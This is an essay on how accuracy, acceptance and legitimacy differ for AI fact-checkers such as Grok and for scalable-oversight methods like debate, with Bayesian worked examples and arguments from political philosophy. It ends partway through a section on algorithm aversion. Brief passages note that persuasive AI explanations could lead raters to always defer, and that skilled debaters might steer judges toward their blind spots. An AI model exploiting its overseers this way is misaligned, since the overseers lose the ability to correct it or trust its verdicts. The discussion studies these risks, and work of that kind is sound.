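# Legitimacy and accuracy in AI-assisted verification: when correct AI verdicts are accepted

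## Being right, being believed and being entitled to decide

AI-assisted verification is the use of AI systems to judge whether statements are true, or to help people judge for themselves. It has two main uses. In fact-checking for the public, an AI system answers someone who doubts a claim. In scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research, people supervise AI systems, usually with help from AI, on questions they could not judge alone.

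Many people already use AI to check claims in public. On the social network X, they tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and a second bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Grok's median delay is 59 seconds. Grok answers publicly, so other people in the thread see the answer too, as *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) notes. X also runs Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write corrections and rate one another's. AI systems now write some of the notes. A note appears under a post only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, a selection method researchers call bridging.

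Developers train AI models partly on human judgments of their output, but people may not be able to judge that output well. Scalable oversight aims to address this problem. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions the AI.

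The two uses can involve the same task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, and some of the workers had help from an AI fact-checker. A sceptical reader on X does the same thing, except that a developer can feed the worker's answer back into a model.

Both uses also assume that people will accept what is correct, an assumption that mostly goes unstated in fact-checking research. For *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) read 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and found that 82 of them presented the technology as a way to limit misinformation. Yet 31% of the papers proposed to identify suspect claims without discussing what would happen to a claim afterwards. Even among the uses that the papers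 described clearly, only 18% came with a citation to any literature suggesting that they would work. The sample favours older papers, which have had time to collect citations. Schlichtkrull and colleagues guess that the benefit may look self-evident to people deep in the field. It isn't, because a flag on a false claim can change people's minds only if they read it and believe it.

Oversight researchers are more open about the assumption. The British agenda describes the aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that for debate to work, truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Whether they do is an empirical question, though experiments have mostly found that judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

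### Four things that come apart

A verdict is a judgment that a specific claim is true, false, misleading or undecided. A checker's accuracy is how often its verdicts match the facts, or the best available expert judgment of them. Because experts disagree, a checker's rate of agreement with them should be compared with their rate of agreement with each other. Renault and colleagues found that, on a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

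People confuse accuracy with acceptance, perceived legitimacy and normative legitimacy. Football illustrates the differences. A linesman whose offside flag matches the video replay nine times in ten is accurate. Acceptance means that the audience believes the verdict or acts on it. Fans who see the flag and conclude that the striker was offside have accepted the call, whether or not he was. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a checker or process is entitled to decide, even when they dislike the result. Losing supporters show this belief when they insist that the referee got it wrong but agree that the call was the referee's to make. Normative legitimacy means being entitled to decide, whatever people believe. A spectator with a perfect view of the line may be right when the officials are wrong, but is still not entitled to disallow the goal.

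The spectator may well be more believable than the referee. Believability depends on source credibility, which is how competent and unbiased an audience takes a source to be. People may find a machine either less or more credible than a person. Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. Algorithm appreciation is giving the same advice more weight when told that it came from an algorithm.

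Perceived legitimacy matters because it can lead people to accept a decision that many of them think is mistaken. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) cite the US Supreme Court's ruling in Bush v. Gore, which settled the contested 2000 presidential election. They note that compliance was swift and the court's standing did not measurably suffer. They argue that even the best process for moderating social media cannot be effective if users reject its authority.

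None of this makes the authority rightful. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), published on the debate site Cato Unbound, the philosopher David Estlund rejects the idea that economists should get more votes because they know more economics, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He adds in *On Bosses* (2006), from the same exchange, that the question isn't rhetorical, since it sometimes has a satisfactory answer. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this settles who should rule. Fabienne Peter gives expertise more weight, arguing in *Political Authority and Expertise* that it can ground legitimate authority, but that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has expertise robust enough to do so. Estlund and Peter are both writing about states, which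 can force people to obey, so how far their arguments apply to a fact-checker depends on how its verdicts affect people.

### Testimony and ruling

A chatbot that answers "no, that photo is from 2019" offers testimony. It gives the reader a reason to believe something, and if the reader disregards it, nothing further happens. A ruling takes effect whether or not the people it affects believe it. When a platform removes a post as false, even readers who think the post is true can no longer see it. A warning label combines testimony and ruling. Readers can ignore it, but the person who wrote the post has no say in whether it appears, so for them it works as a ruling.

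A training signal is a ruling, since it changes a model without needing the model's agreement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to label rewards, so the judge's decision about an answer becomes the score used to train the model.

Oversight therefore contains both steps. A person decides whether to believe an AI's testimony, and that verdict then governs an AI. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that much of the research concerns verdicts used in training, whereas after a model's release the overseer is often just a user deciding whether to accept one answer. A user who accepts a bad argument ends up with one false belief, while a judge who accepts it during training rewards the model for making more arguments like it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises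 the possibility that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI assistant, in which case the AI would in effect be deciding the verdict.

Testimony needs credibility above all. Estlund's question hardly applies to it, because a person who testifies isn't giving anyone orders. The question does apply to rulings, and most strongly to those that enforce a contested verdict, meaning one that a substantial part of its audience disputes, whether or not experts do.

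### Accurate or not, accepted or not

A verdict can be accurate or inaccurate, and its audience can accept or reject it, which makes four combinations. Accepting a verdict is not the same as believing the post, since someone who accepts the verdict "false" rejects the post. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that provides data on all four combinations. People judged claims about COVID-19 before and after questioning an AI consultant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that argued for the right answer in about half of 448 sessions. Multiplying out the reported percentages gives these counts.

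| | Judge ended up agreeing | Judge ended up disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant right (218 sessions) | 183 | 35 |
| Consultant wrong (230 sessions) | 144 | 86 |

The judges ended up agreeing with 84% of the correct advice and 63% of the incorrect advice. Some had held the same view from the start, so the table doesn't show how many were persuaded. Fact-checkers worry about cases like the 35 sessions in the top right, where judges disagreed with a correct verdict. But in the 86 sessions below them, judges were right to disagree because the verdict was incorrect. An audience that learned never to refuse a verdict would accept those incorrect verdicts too.

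Let p be the share of verdicts that are right, a the share of right verdicts that people accept, and b the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. On true-or-false questions, the audience is right in a share pa + (1 − p)(1 − b) of cases. For these sessions that comes to 60%, the figure Rahman and colleagues report. If every judge had agreed with the consultant every time, accuracy would have dropped to 49%. If a friendlier tone raises a and b by the same amount d, the audience's accuracy changes by d(2p − 1), which is about zero for a consultant who is right half the time. With a checker that is right nine times in ten, ten extra points of acceptance add nine points of accuracy from correct verdicts and lose one to errors that people had previously resisted, for a net gain of eight. A rise in acceptance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing p, and even with a good checker it spreads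 that checker's mistakes.

People follow AI verdicts even when the verdicts are wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, before and after consulting a chatbot. In the first of their two studies, trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points on average when the chatbot correctly labelled it true, and fell by about as much, 0.96 points, when the chatbot wrongly labelled it false. Trust in a false headline fell by 0.78 points after a correct verdict and rose by 0.45 after a wrong one. The net effect was good because the chatbots were right at least 80% of the time.

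The better aim is to get people to accept more correct verdicts without accepting more wrong ones, and this seems possible, at least for a while. Jain and colleagues looked at sentences on which their AI checker had low confidence. Where the checker was right, workers without help got 71.3% correct, and workers who saw its reasoning and verdicts got 86%. Where it was wrong, workers who saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than those without help. Workers who saw only search results and quoted evidence got 79.3% correct where the checker was right, and did not do detectably worse than those without help where it was wrong. This was the only version that improved accuracy overall. The benefit had disappeared by a later round, when the workers had more practice.

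### Discernment

Audiences often start out unsure, so researchers also measure discernment, the gap between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, average belief is 60 for a set of true headlines and 40 for a set of false ones, so discernment is 20. A checker then lowers both averages by 10. Researchers who tracked only the false headlines would report that belief in them had fallen by a quarter. But discernment is still 20, because the audience has become more suspicious of both sets without getting better at telling true from false.

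A checker can also reduce discernment. If it takes 10 points off the false headlines and 15 off the true ones, discernment falls by 5 points, to 15. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested a model that was good at spotting false headlines but, according to He and colleagues, called only 15% of the true ones true. Doubt about true claims is not rare either. Wack and Warren found that when X users asked about a post and Grok answered with a plain true or false, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true.

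### What each kind of evidence can show

Zhang and colleagues prove that when a person tests an AI's claim through a series of small checks, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of the chances that each round goes properly, provided the person can finish enough checks in time. If each round goes properly 95% of the time and the claim must pass ten, the guaranteed minimum is only about 60%. Adding checks to catch false claims therefore also gives true claims more chances to fail. The proof cannot establish how often rounds go properly in practice. The mathematics of debate has a similar gap. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* addresses it by assuming that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but skilled debaters might steer towards exactly those questions.

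Experiments can quantify such assumptions because the experimenter knows which verdicts are right and controls who sees them. They can also reveal things participants would not report about themselves. Recchia and colleagues let people research an AI's answers online and found that they grew more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. But experiments are artificial. Participants in He and colleagues' studies had to talk to the chatbot before giving their second rating, whereas people on X can ignore Grok.

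Perceived legitimacy is a belief, so the obvious way to study it is to survey people. But majority approval does not make a checker's authority rightful, and people may not act the way they say they would. JMIR, a medical research publisher, reported in 2026 that far less is known about how the public views AI fact-checking tools than about how it views human checkers.

Field data record what people do when no researcher is questioning them, but seldom what they conclude. Wack and Warren, for example, collected 47,899 queries to Grok but could not observe whether the people who asked believed the replies. Renault and colleagues addressed this by adding a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to their records from X. The AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But participants' responses split along party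 lines when they knew that a check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity.

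## Theory: two reasons to refuse a correct verdict

The split over Grok's fact-checks may reflect more than partisanship. The date of a photograph doesn't depend on who reports it, but people who can't check the date themselves have little else to go on. Philosophers and psychologists have worked out how someone in that position ought to reason, and careful reasoning will sometimes lead them to reject a correct verdict. Political philosophers raise a different concern, that someone may suspect a checker is right and still object to its deciding the matter for everyone else.

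### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinion firm enough to settle the dispute and no time to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, because a juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. It is harder to find a comparable check for an expert such as a virologist.

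Novices can look for evidence in the experts' own arguments, but much of what experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric. It belongs to their specialism, and a novice cannot tell whether it is true. Novices may be able to judge only the exoteric statements, which fall outside the specialism. Still, if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence about who knows more, even for a listener who can't assess the answers. AI debate relies partly on this kind of evidence whenever the judge knows less than the debaters. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may come from mastery of the subject or merely from coaching. Language models reply quickly and smoothly about almost everything, so a reader learns very little from their fluency.

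Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence: agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and past track record.

Agreement is often weaker evidence than it seems. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing, however reliable the guru is. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to prove more generally that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a chatbot labels 90% of true claims and 10% of false claims as "true". When it labels a claim "true", the odds that the claim is true rise ninefold. If a second chatbot of the same quality makes its mistakes independently and gives the same label, the odds rise 81-fold in total. If it makes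 exactly the same mistakes as the first, perhaps because both were trained on the same web pages, the odds still rise only ninefold. A second checker doesn't have to be completely independent to add evidence, since it can also do so by reading the first one's reasons and checking them closely for errors.

Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People seem to use this kind of evidence fairly well. In two experiments in *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), participants discounted advice from selfish speakers who stood to gain by misleading them, and discounted it less when the speaker seemed benevolent. When speaker and listener shared the pay-off, the speaker's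 incentive made participants trust the advice more. A reader who wants to know who owns a chatbot before believing it is showing the same vigilance.

Track records look even more promising, because an esoteric statement can later become exoteric. For example, anyone can check an expert's eclipse prediction by looking up on the day. Contested verdicts can rarely be settled this way. People who dispute a checker's verdict on a vaccine will also dispute counting it as one of the checker's successes. Many listeners will therefore judge a checker partly by whether it agrees with what they already believe.

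### What a correction costs the checker

Judging a source by whether it agrees with you can be good reasoning, even though it sounds like bias. Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional accounts of argument pay little attention to the reliability of the person arguing. A Bayesian account can include it. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published an influential model of this kind in 2003, and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain and test it in *Formal models of source reliability*.

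In the model, a listener hears a source say that some claim is true. The listener starts with a belief, h, which is the probability that the claim is true, and some trust, r, which is the probability that the source is reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source ignores the truth and says "true" with a fixed probability, a. After hearing "true", the listener's trust becomes

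hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Trust rises if h is greater than a and falls if h is smaller. If an unreliable source is no better than a coin toss, a is one half, so trust rises when the source says something the listener already thought more likely than not, and falls when the source says something the listener thought unlikely. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who loses credibility by announcing that the Earth is flat. In its experiments, people made this adjustment without prompting and also gave less weight to claims from less reliable sources.

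Real checkers make honest mistakes, and people suspect them of favoring one verdict, so a slightly modified model allows for both. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and an AI checker labels it "false". A reliable checker labels 90% of false claims and 10% of true claims "false". A biased checker labels every claim "false".

In the first case, the listener is certain that the checker is reliable. Out of 100 claims like this one, 80 are true, and the checker wrongly calls 8 of them false. The other 20 are false, and the checker calls 18 of them false. Only 8 of the 26 "false" verdicts are therefore on true claims, so after hearing one, the listener's belief that the claim is true should drop from 80% to 8/26, or about 31%.

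A listener might instead think the checker is equally likely to be reliable or biased. Out of 200 such claims, half would then go to a reliable checker and half to a biased one. The reliable checker would label 26 of its claims false, as before. The biased one would label all 100 of its claims false, although 80 are true. Of the 126 claims labeled false, 88 are true, so the listener's belief in the claim falls only to 70%. Only 26 of the 126 verdicts come from the reliable checker, so trust in the checker falls from 50% to 21%.

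A third listener is just as unsure about the checker but thought the claim only 30% likely to be true. The same counting gives 66 "false" verdicts from the reliable checker and 100 from the biased one, so this listener's trust in the checker ends up at 40%.

| Listener | Belief before | Belief after | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the claim, trusts the checker | 80% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
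| Believes the claim, unsure of the checker | 80% | 70% | 50% | 21% |
| Doubts the claim, unsure of the checker | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% |

All three heard the same verdict and reasoned in the same way. A checker loses credibility by correcting a firm belief, even when the verdict is right and the listener reasons correctly. The listener doesn't know that the verdict is right, but does know that an honest checker would call only about a quarter of such claims false, while a biased one would call all of them false. A listener who is 80% sure of a claim would have to start out about 86% sure that the checker was reliable for the verdict to bring their confidence in the claim below 50%.

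The sceptical listener in the last row lost some trust too, despite being inclined to agree. A checker that always says "false" would have said "false" here as well, so the verdict is no evidence that the checker is unbiased. If the listeners suspected incompetence instead, and the unreliable checker tossed a coin, the same verdict would raise the sceptic's trust to 57% and lower the believer's only to 34%. Suspected bias therefore reduces trust more than suspected incompetence does, and a verdict the listener agrees with can't restore it. A verdict that the biased checker would not have given could. In this crude example any "true" verdict would do, but people more often suspect a checker of favouring a political side, and then the verdict has to go against that side.

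Listeners may still have no good way to find out which checkers are reliable. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who each received ten reports from one source about one claim. Some revised their trust in the source as the reports came in, while others kept it fixed at 66%. When the listeners began with no information about the claim, those who revised their trust ended up with beliefs hardly more accurate than those who didn't. They also failed to notice when a source was consistently wrong, because they started out mildly trusting it and so took its consistency as a reason to trust it more. Merdes and colleagues conclude that the models can't determine a source's reliability without some record of past results. They point out that people who use a medical test don't try to learn how good it is by using it, because it went through extensive trials before it reached the market. A published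 test of an AI checker on claims whose answers nobody disputes could serve the same purpose, although listeners might wonder whether good results on those claims carry over to disputed ones.

The loss of trust can also spread disagreement to new topics. Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*, simulated two groups with the same initial opinion of an authority. One group thought claims from a certain perspective were 80% likely to be true, and the other thought they were 20% likely. The authority then debunked five of the claims. The groups came to agree about the claims in only a minority of 243 versions of the simulation, which had different starting opinions and degrees of certainty. When the groups were confident about the topic and unsure about the authority, they kept their views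 on the topic and came to disagree about the authority, with the believers deciding that it was biased and cared little for accuracy. Radkani and colleagues then gave both groups a new topic, on which each started at 50% without much confidence. After five more debunkings, the groups were about 8 percentage points apart in the median simulation and about 30 points apart in the worst.

Debunking brought the groups together more often when they were unsure about the topic, when they were confident that the authority cared about accuracy, and when they thought the authority favoured the side it was debunking. These results come from simulations of ideal reasoners with a particular picture of what motivates an authority, so they can't show how often real audiences split for these reasons. They do show that ideal reasoners can split, so different reactions to Grok among Democrats and Republicans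 are, on their own, poor evidence that either group is reasoning badly.

### When it hardly matters who is speaking

Goldman imagines a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. A passer-by has much more reason to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old. But if the stranger also hands over a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean (a program that tests each step against fixed rules) accepts it, the stranger's age hardly matters.

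The Bayesian model explains why. A report is strong evidence when it would be very unlikely if the claim were false. How unlikely depends on the speaker's honesty and competence for an ordinary assertion, but almost entirely on the program for a computer-checked proof. Suppose a listener thinks a theorem is only 20% likely to be true, and that its author would have had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof even if it were. If the program would accept a proof of a false theorem only once in a million attempts, the accepted proof still raises the listener's belief to 99.6%.

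Some trust is still necessary. The program might have a bug that a dishonest author could exploit. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the ordinary mathematical theorem, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is no use. But anyone with the skill can inspect the program and the formal statement, and people who doubt one theorem can look at how the program has handled others.

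Hardly any of the claims that people argue about online allow this, though some partly do. If a chatbot says a photo is from 2019 and links to a newspaper that printed it that year, a reader who clicks has to trust the newspaper's archive but no longer has to trust the chatbot. If the chatbot says a government's budget caused a recession, the reader can't check the claim this way, and everything in the worked example applies.

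### What makes you boss?

Suppose now that credibility is not the problem, because a checker is accurate and nearly everyone knows it. It still doesn't follow that its verdicts should take effect. Estlund's argument for this is about government, where the rival view is that the people who know best should rule. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, takes that view apart as follows:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
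2. Some people know better than others which ones they are.
3. Those people should therefore rule.

Estlund accepts the first two steps. Hardly anyone believes that no one knows better than anyone else, though that would be an easy way to avoid rule by experts. The mistake is inferring the conclusion from those steps, which Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. Patients have good reason to believe their doctor, but the doctor's right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent. Estlund's point is that expertise can't substitute for consent, though it is tempting to use it that way because most people have never consented to their government.

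A defender of the experts could repair the argument by adding a premise, that knowing better does confer a right to rule. To block this, Estlund needs an argument about what makes power rightful:

1. Power over people needs a justification that every qualified point of view can accept.
2. A point of view can be qualified even if it is mistaken.
3. Whichever group of experts anyone proposes, someone with a qualified point of view could doubt that they are the ones who know best.
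4. So their expertise, even if it is real, does not justify their ruling.

The word "qualified" excludes people whose objections should carry no weight. Without some such limit, a Nazi could veto any principle of equality by refusing to accept it. The second premise excludes the opposite extreme, on which only true beliefs count. Estlund argues that even if the pope really had a direct line to God, it would not follow that the state may force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine. The third premise requires only that the doubt be reasonable, even if it is mistaken. Writing on Cato Unbound about extra votes for economists and graduates, Estlund declined to say whether there was strong reason to doubt that they would decide better, because it was enough that a reasonable citizen could doubt it.

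The argument depends most on its first premise, which is also the easiest to attack. Estlund gives examples of disqualified views, mainly crazy or vicious ones, but leaves the full list open. In fact-checking, someone who thinks checkers lean to the left is surely qualified, but it is less clear whether someone who thinks vaccines contain microchips is. If that person is qualified too, almost anyone can veto any checker. If not, somebody has to decide which factual beliefs disqualify a person, which is very close to the job the checker was supposed to do.

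Estlund still holds that accuracy is relevant to power. If only fairness mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin tosses, since everyone would have the same lack of influence over the result. Estlund's model is the jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, at least within limits. Vigilantes may not punish someone whom a jury has acquitted. The verdict has this force because trials tend to get things right and because people with very different views can accept the procedure. A more accurate body that lacked such acceptance would not have the same force. A verdict does not oblige anyone to change their mind, and Estlund says that people may use whatever sources they think best in forming opinions about justice.

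### Deferring to whoever does better

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher of law Joseph Raz judges an authority by whether it helps the people subject to it, rather than by whether people with different views could accept it, as Estlund does. Under what Raz calls the normal justification thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying that person's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. For example, if a food safety agency knows far more about bacteria than the public does, people will do better at avoiding food poisoning by obeying the agency than by smelling their food. On Raz's view, the agency's directive then replaces their own assessment instead of being one more thing to weigh.

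Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, side with Raz's critics. In their example, an investor with an excellent record has a spendthrift friend. The investor cares about the friend's welfare and would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to take over the friend's bank account. Raz can reply that his theory also limits authority to matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. That condition explains why the investor lacks authority, but it also means that accuracy alone does not settle who has it.

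*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as compensation for the subject's own unreliability, and only if obeying the expert doesn't leave the subject with very similar difficulties. Goldman's novice could face this problem. Someone who can't tell which medical claims are true may be no better at telling which medical authority to obey. A rule of obeying the best expert then helps only those who can identify one.

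Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), extended Raz's idea from action to belief. If an authority is more likely than a listener to reach the truth on some question, the authority's belief gives the listener a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces the listener's other reasons. The argument for this is based on track records. Suppose an authority is right 90% of the time and a listener 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of true-or-false questions, and the authority will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. A listener who always defers is right 90% of the time. A listener who sides with their own judgment in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, is right 80% of the time.

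Critics focus on the words "chosen at random", since a listener who could pick out the other 7 disagreements would outperform the authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) builds an account of deference around this possibility. It treats a reliable AI system's output as one strong reason among others, and rejects the view that the output should replace the user's own reasons. On this account, users should defer by default but hold back or reconsider when the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, when there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

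In the worked example, the fully trusting listener combined the verdict with a prior belief of 80% and ended at 31%. A follower of Zagzebski would set the 80% aside, start from an even chance and end at 10%. Which approach is better depends on where the 80% came from. Counting posts again is a mistake if the checker has already read and discounted them, but a listener who witnessed the disputed event would make a worse mistake by ignoring what they saw. Lange's fourth condition covers the witness. Anyone who has "done their own research" can also use it as an excuse, because people can easily believe they meet the condition and often can't tell what a chatbot took into account.

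### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

Zagzebski was writing about people. In the usual sense, an epistemic authority is someone who knows or understands much more about a subject than the people who rely on them, and it is controversial whether a language model knows or understands anything. The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that philosophers should revise the definition so that an AI system can qualify. Lange agrees, arguing that some AI systems already serve people as authorities, which counts against any definition that requires an authority to have beliefs. This functional view requires only that the system be in a much better position than the user and able to help the user reach the truth.

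*Experts or Authorities* (2024) rejects the argument that high predictive accuracy makes an AI system an expert, and with it the claim that people have a duty to rely on accurate predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think much of this dispute is irrelevant, because an AI system could be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert. They suggest that AI may be a new case of something that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes modelling AI systems as testifiers.

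The functional view seems right for someone deciding whether to believe a fact-check. People rely on a thermometer without asking whether it understands heat, and the Bayesian listener likewise needs to know only how the checker behaves, meaning how often it labels true and false claims "false" and whether it is biased. But a thermometer is easy to test against other thermometers, and Lange argues that the errors of AI systems are unusually hard to spot. Human experts hesitate, contradict themselves or break the rules of their field, whereas the AI systems he has in mind show no self-doubt and give no accessible reasons. This description fits a program that reads X-rays better than it fits a chatbot, which can give reasons and express doubt. Still, a chatbot's reasons may only make its verdict sound plausible, and Goldman's novice can't tell when that is the case.

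### An answer and a label

These accounts give different results for a chatbot's answer and a platform's label.

When someone tags Grok under a post, the answer is only testimony, so Estlund's question hardly arises. Zagzebski's test still applies, under which people should defer if the chatbot is more likely than they are to be right on that kind of question and they have good grounds for thinking so. The second condition matters because the definition of epistemic authority that Lange adopts requires the listener to recognise the authority correctly. As in the worked example, people without good evidence that Grok is reliable break no rule by declining to defer, even if Grok is in fact more reliable than they are.

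A platform's label on a post is a harder case. It might pass Raz's thesis easily. Readers have reason to avoid being fooled, and the poster has reason not to mislead others, so if the label is more accurate than they are, both do better by accepting it. Estlund's test is stricter. The poster may believe, wrongly but not unreasonably, that the checker is biased, and being told that the checker is accurate won't help, because the poster doubts exactly that. A justification would have to point to something both sides could accept, such as a jury-like procedure with evidence, a chance to reply and a decent record. The bridging rule in Community Notes partly resembles such a procedure, but it relies on the ratings people actually give, whereas Estlund's test concerns what qualified people could accept.

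Stone and Mittelstadt define power as the ability to decide unilaterally on matters that affect other people's interests, and they argue that private companies have plenty of it. On that view, a standard designed for states that can imprison people could also apply to a label, though this may seem excessive. They do not think every kind of power needs the same justification, and they consider three possible justifications.

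Consent can work when people know what they are agreeing to and have reasonable alternatives. It may be enough for a hobbyist who can post bird photographs on another website, but it is weaker for a journalist or a candidate whose audience is all on one platform. Public reason, which requires a justification that no reasonable person would reject, suits basic constitutional questions but cannot settle details. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is how to balance wrongly jailing people who would not reoffend against releasing people who would. A platform faces the same kind of choice when it decides how sure it must be before calling a post false. Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which elected bodies set general limits and leave the technical decisions to experts, as legislatures do with insurance companies. The drawback for fact-checks is that a government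 would be setting rules for checking claims about itself.

Stone and Mittelstadt also allow that companies already hold many legitimate powers and need not justify them again each time they automate something. A platform that is entitled to label posts by hand may also be entitled to label them by machine. But automation can bring in new decision-makers. When American courts began to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, its maker Northpointe gained some of the state's influence over who stayed in jail. If a platform buys its verdicts from an AI company, that company similarly gains a say over posts on a site it doesn't run, and the users' agreement with the platform doesn't obviously cover this.

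### Whether legitimacy bears on belief

One objection to focusing on entitlement is that whether a claim is true does not depend on who has the right to say so. On this view, readers who reject a correct fact-check because nobody elected the fact-checker commit the expert/boss fallacy in reverse, by reasoning from "you are not the boss" to "you are not correct". If the aim is for people to believe true things, a checker should work on being accurate and credible and leave questions of legitimacy to governments.

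As far as testimony goes, the objection is nearly right, except that the way a checker operates can be evidence about its reliability. If a company chooses in private which claims to check, and nobody can appeal, a listener may reasonably think bias more likely, and the worked example shows how much even a moderate suspicion matters. One experiment has tested such suspicion directly by labelling ChatGPT as biased. But here the lack of accountability matters only as evidence about reliability, so someone with good independent evidence that the checker was accurate should still believe it.

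The objection fails when a verdict acts as a ruling, as a label does for the person who wrote the post. A ranking system that moves doubtful posts down the feed goes further, because fewer people see the post and neither they nor its author may know why. This happens whatever anyone believes, so an author who complains of being ranked down on the strength of a disputed verdict is not confusing authority with truth. Even plain answers may give a system something like power if it gives enough of them. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, treats AI's influence on how people revise their beliefs as a subject with normative implications of its own. A person whom a popular chatbot wrongly calls a liar in front of thousands is harmed by a decision in which they had no part.

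Popularity does not make a checker legitimate either. Psychologists who study procedural justice have learned much about what makes people see a decision as fair, but Stone and Mittelstadt stress that the public can misplace its trust, as it did with Enron. They think the risk is greater with automated systems, which seem objective, are often proprietary and become harder to question once people use them every day.

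The problem is clearest when verdicts are used to train models. If a developer trains a model on a debate judge's decision, the people who later use the model never see the verdict, so they cannot believe or disbelieve it, or point to it and object as a reader could with a label. Nobody has grounds for complaint if the question was whether a piece of code runs, since users on every side want code that runs. But when the question is whether a minimum wage destroys jobs, the judge settles it for users who disagree with one another, and most of them will not know that anybody decided it.

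## Experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation

People may care whether a checker is a person or a machine, even when both are equally reliable and the difference shouldn't matter in theory. Psychologists began studying this well before chatbots existed, mostly with statistical models that forecast things like exam results. Three papers shaped the debate, and the third seems to contradict the first.

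### Watching a model make mistakes

Formulas usually forecast better than people do, by 10% on average in one review of 136 studies, yet people often stick with the human forecaster. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that this happens because people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

In the first experiment, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read a few facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that person later did compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each, a second group watched the model do this, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus on ten more applicants would depend on their own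 forecasts or the model's. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

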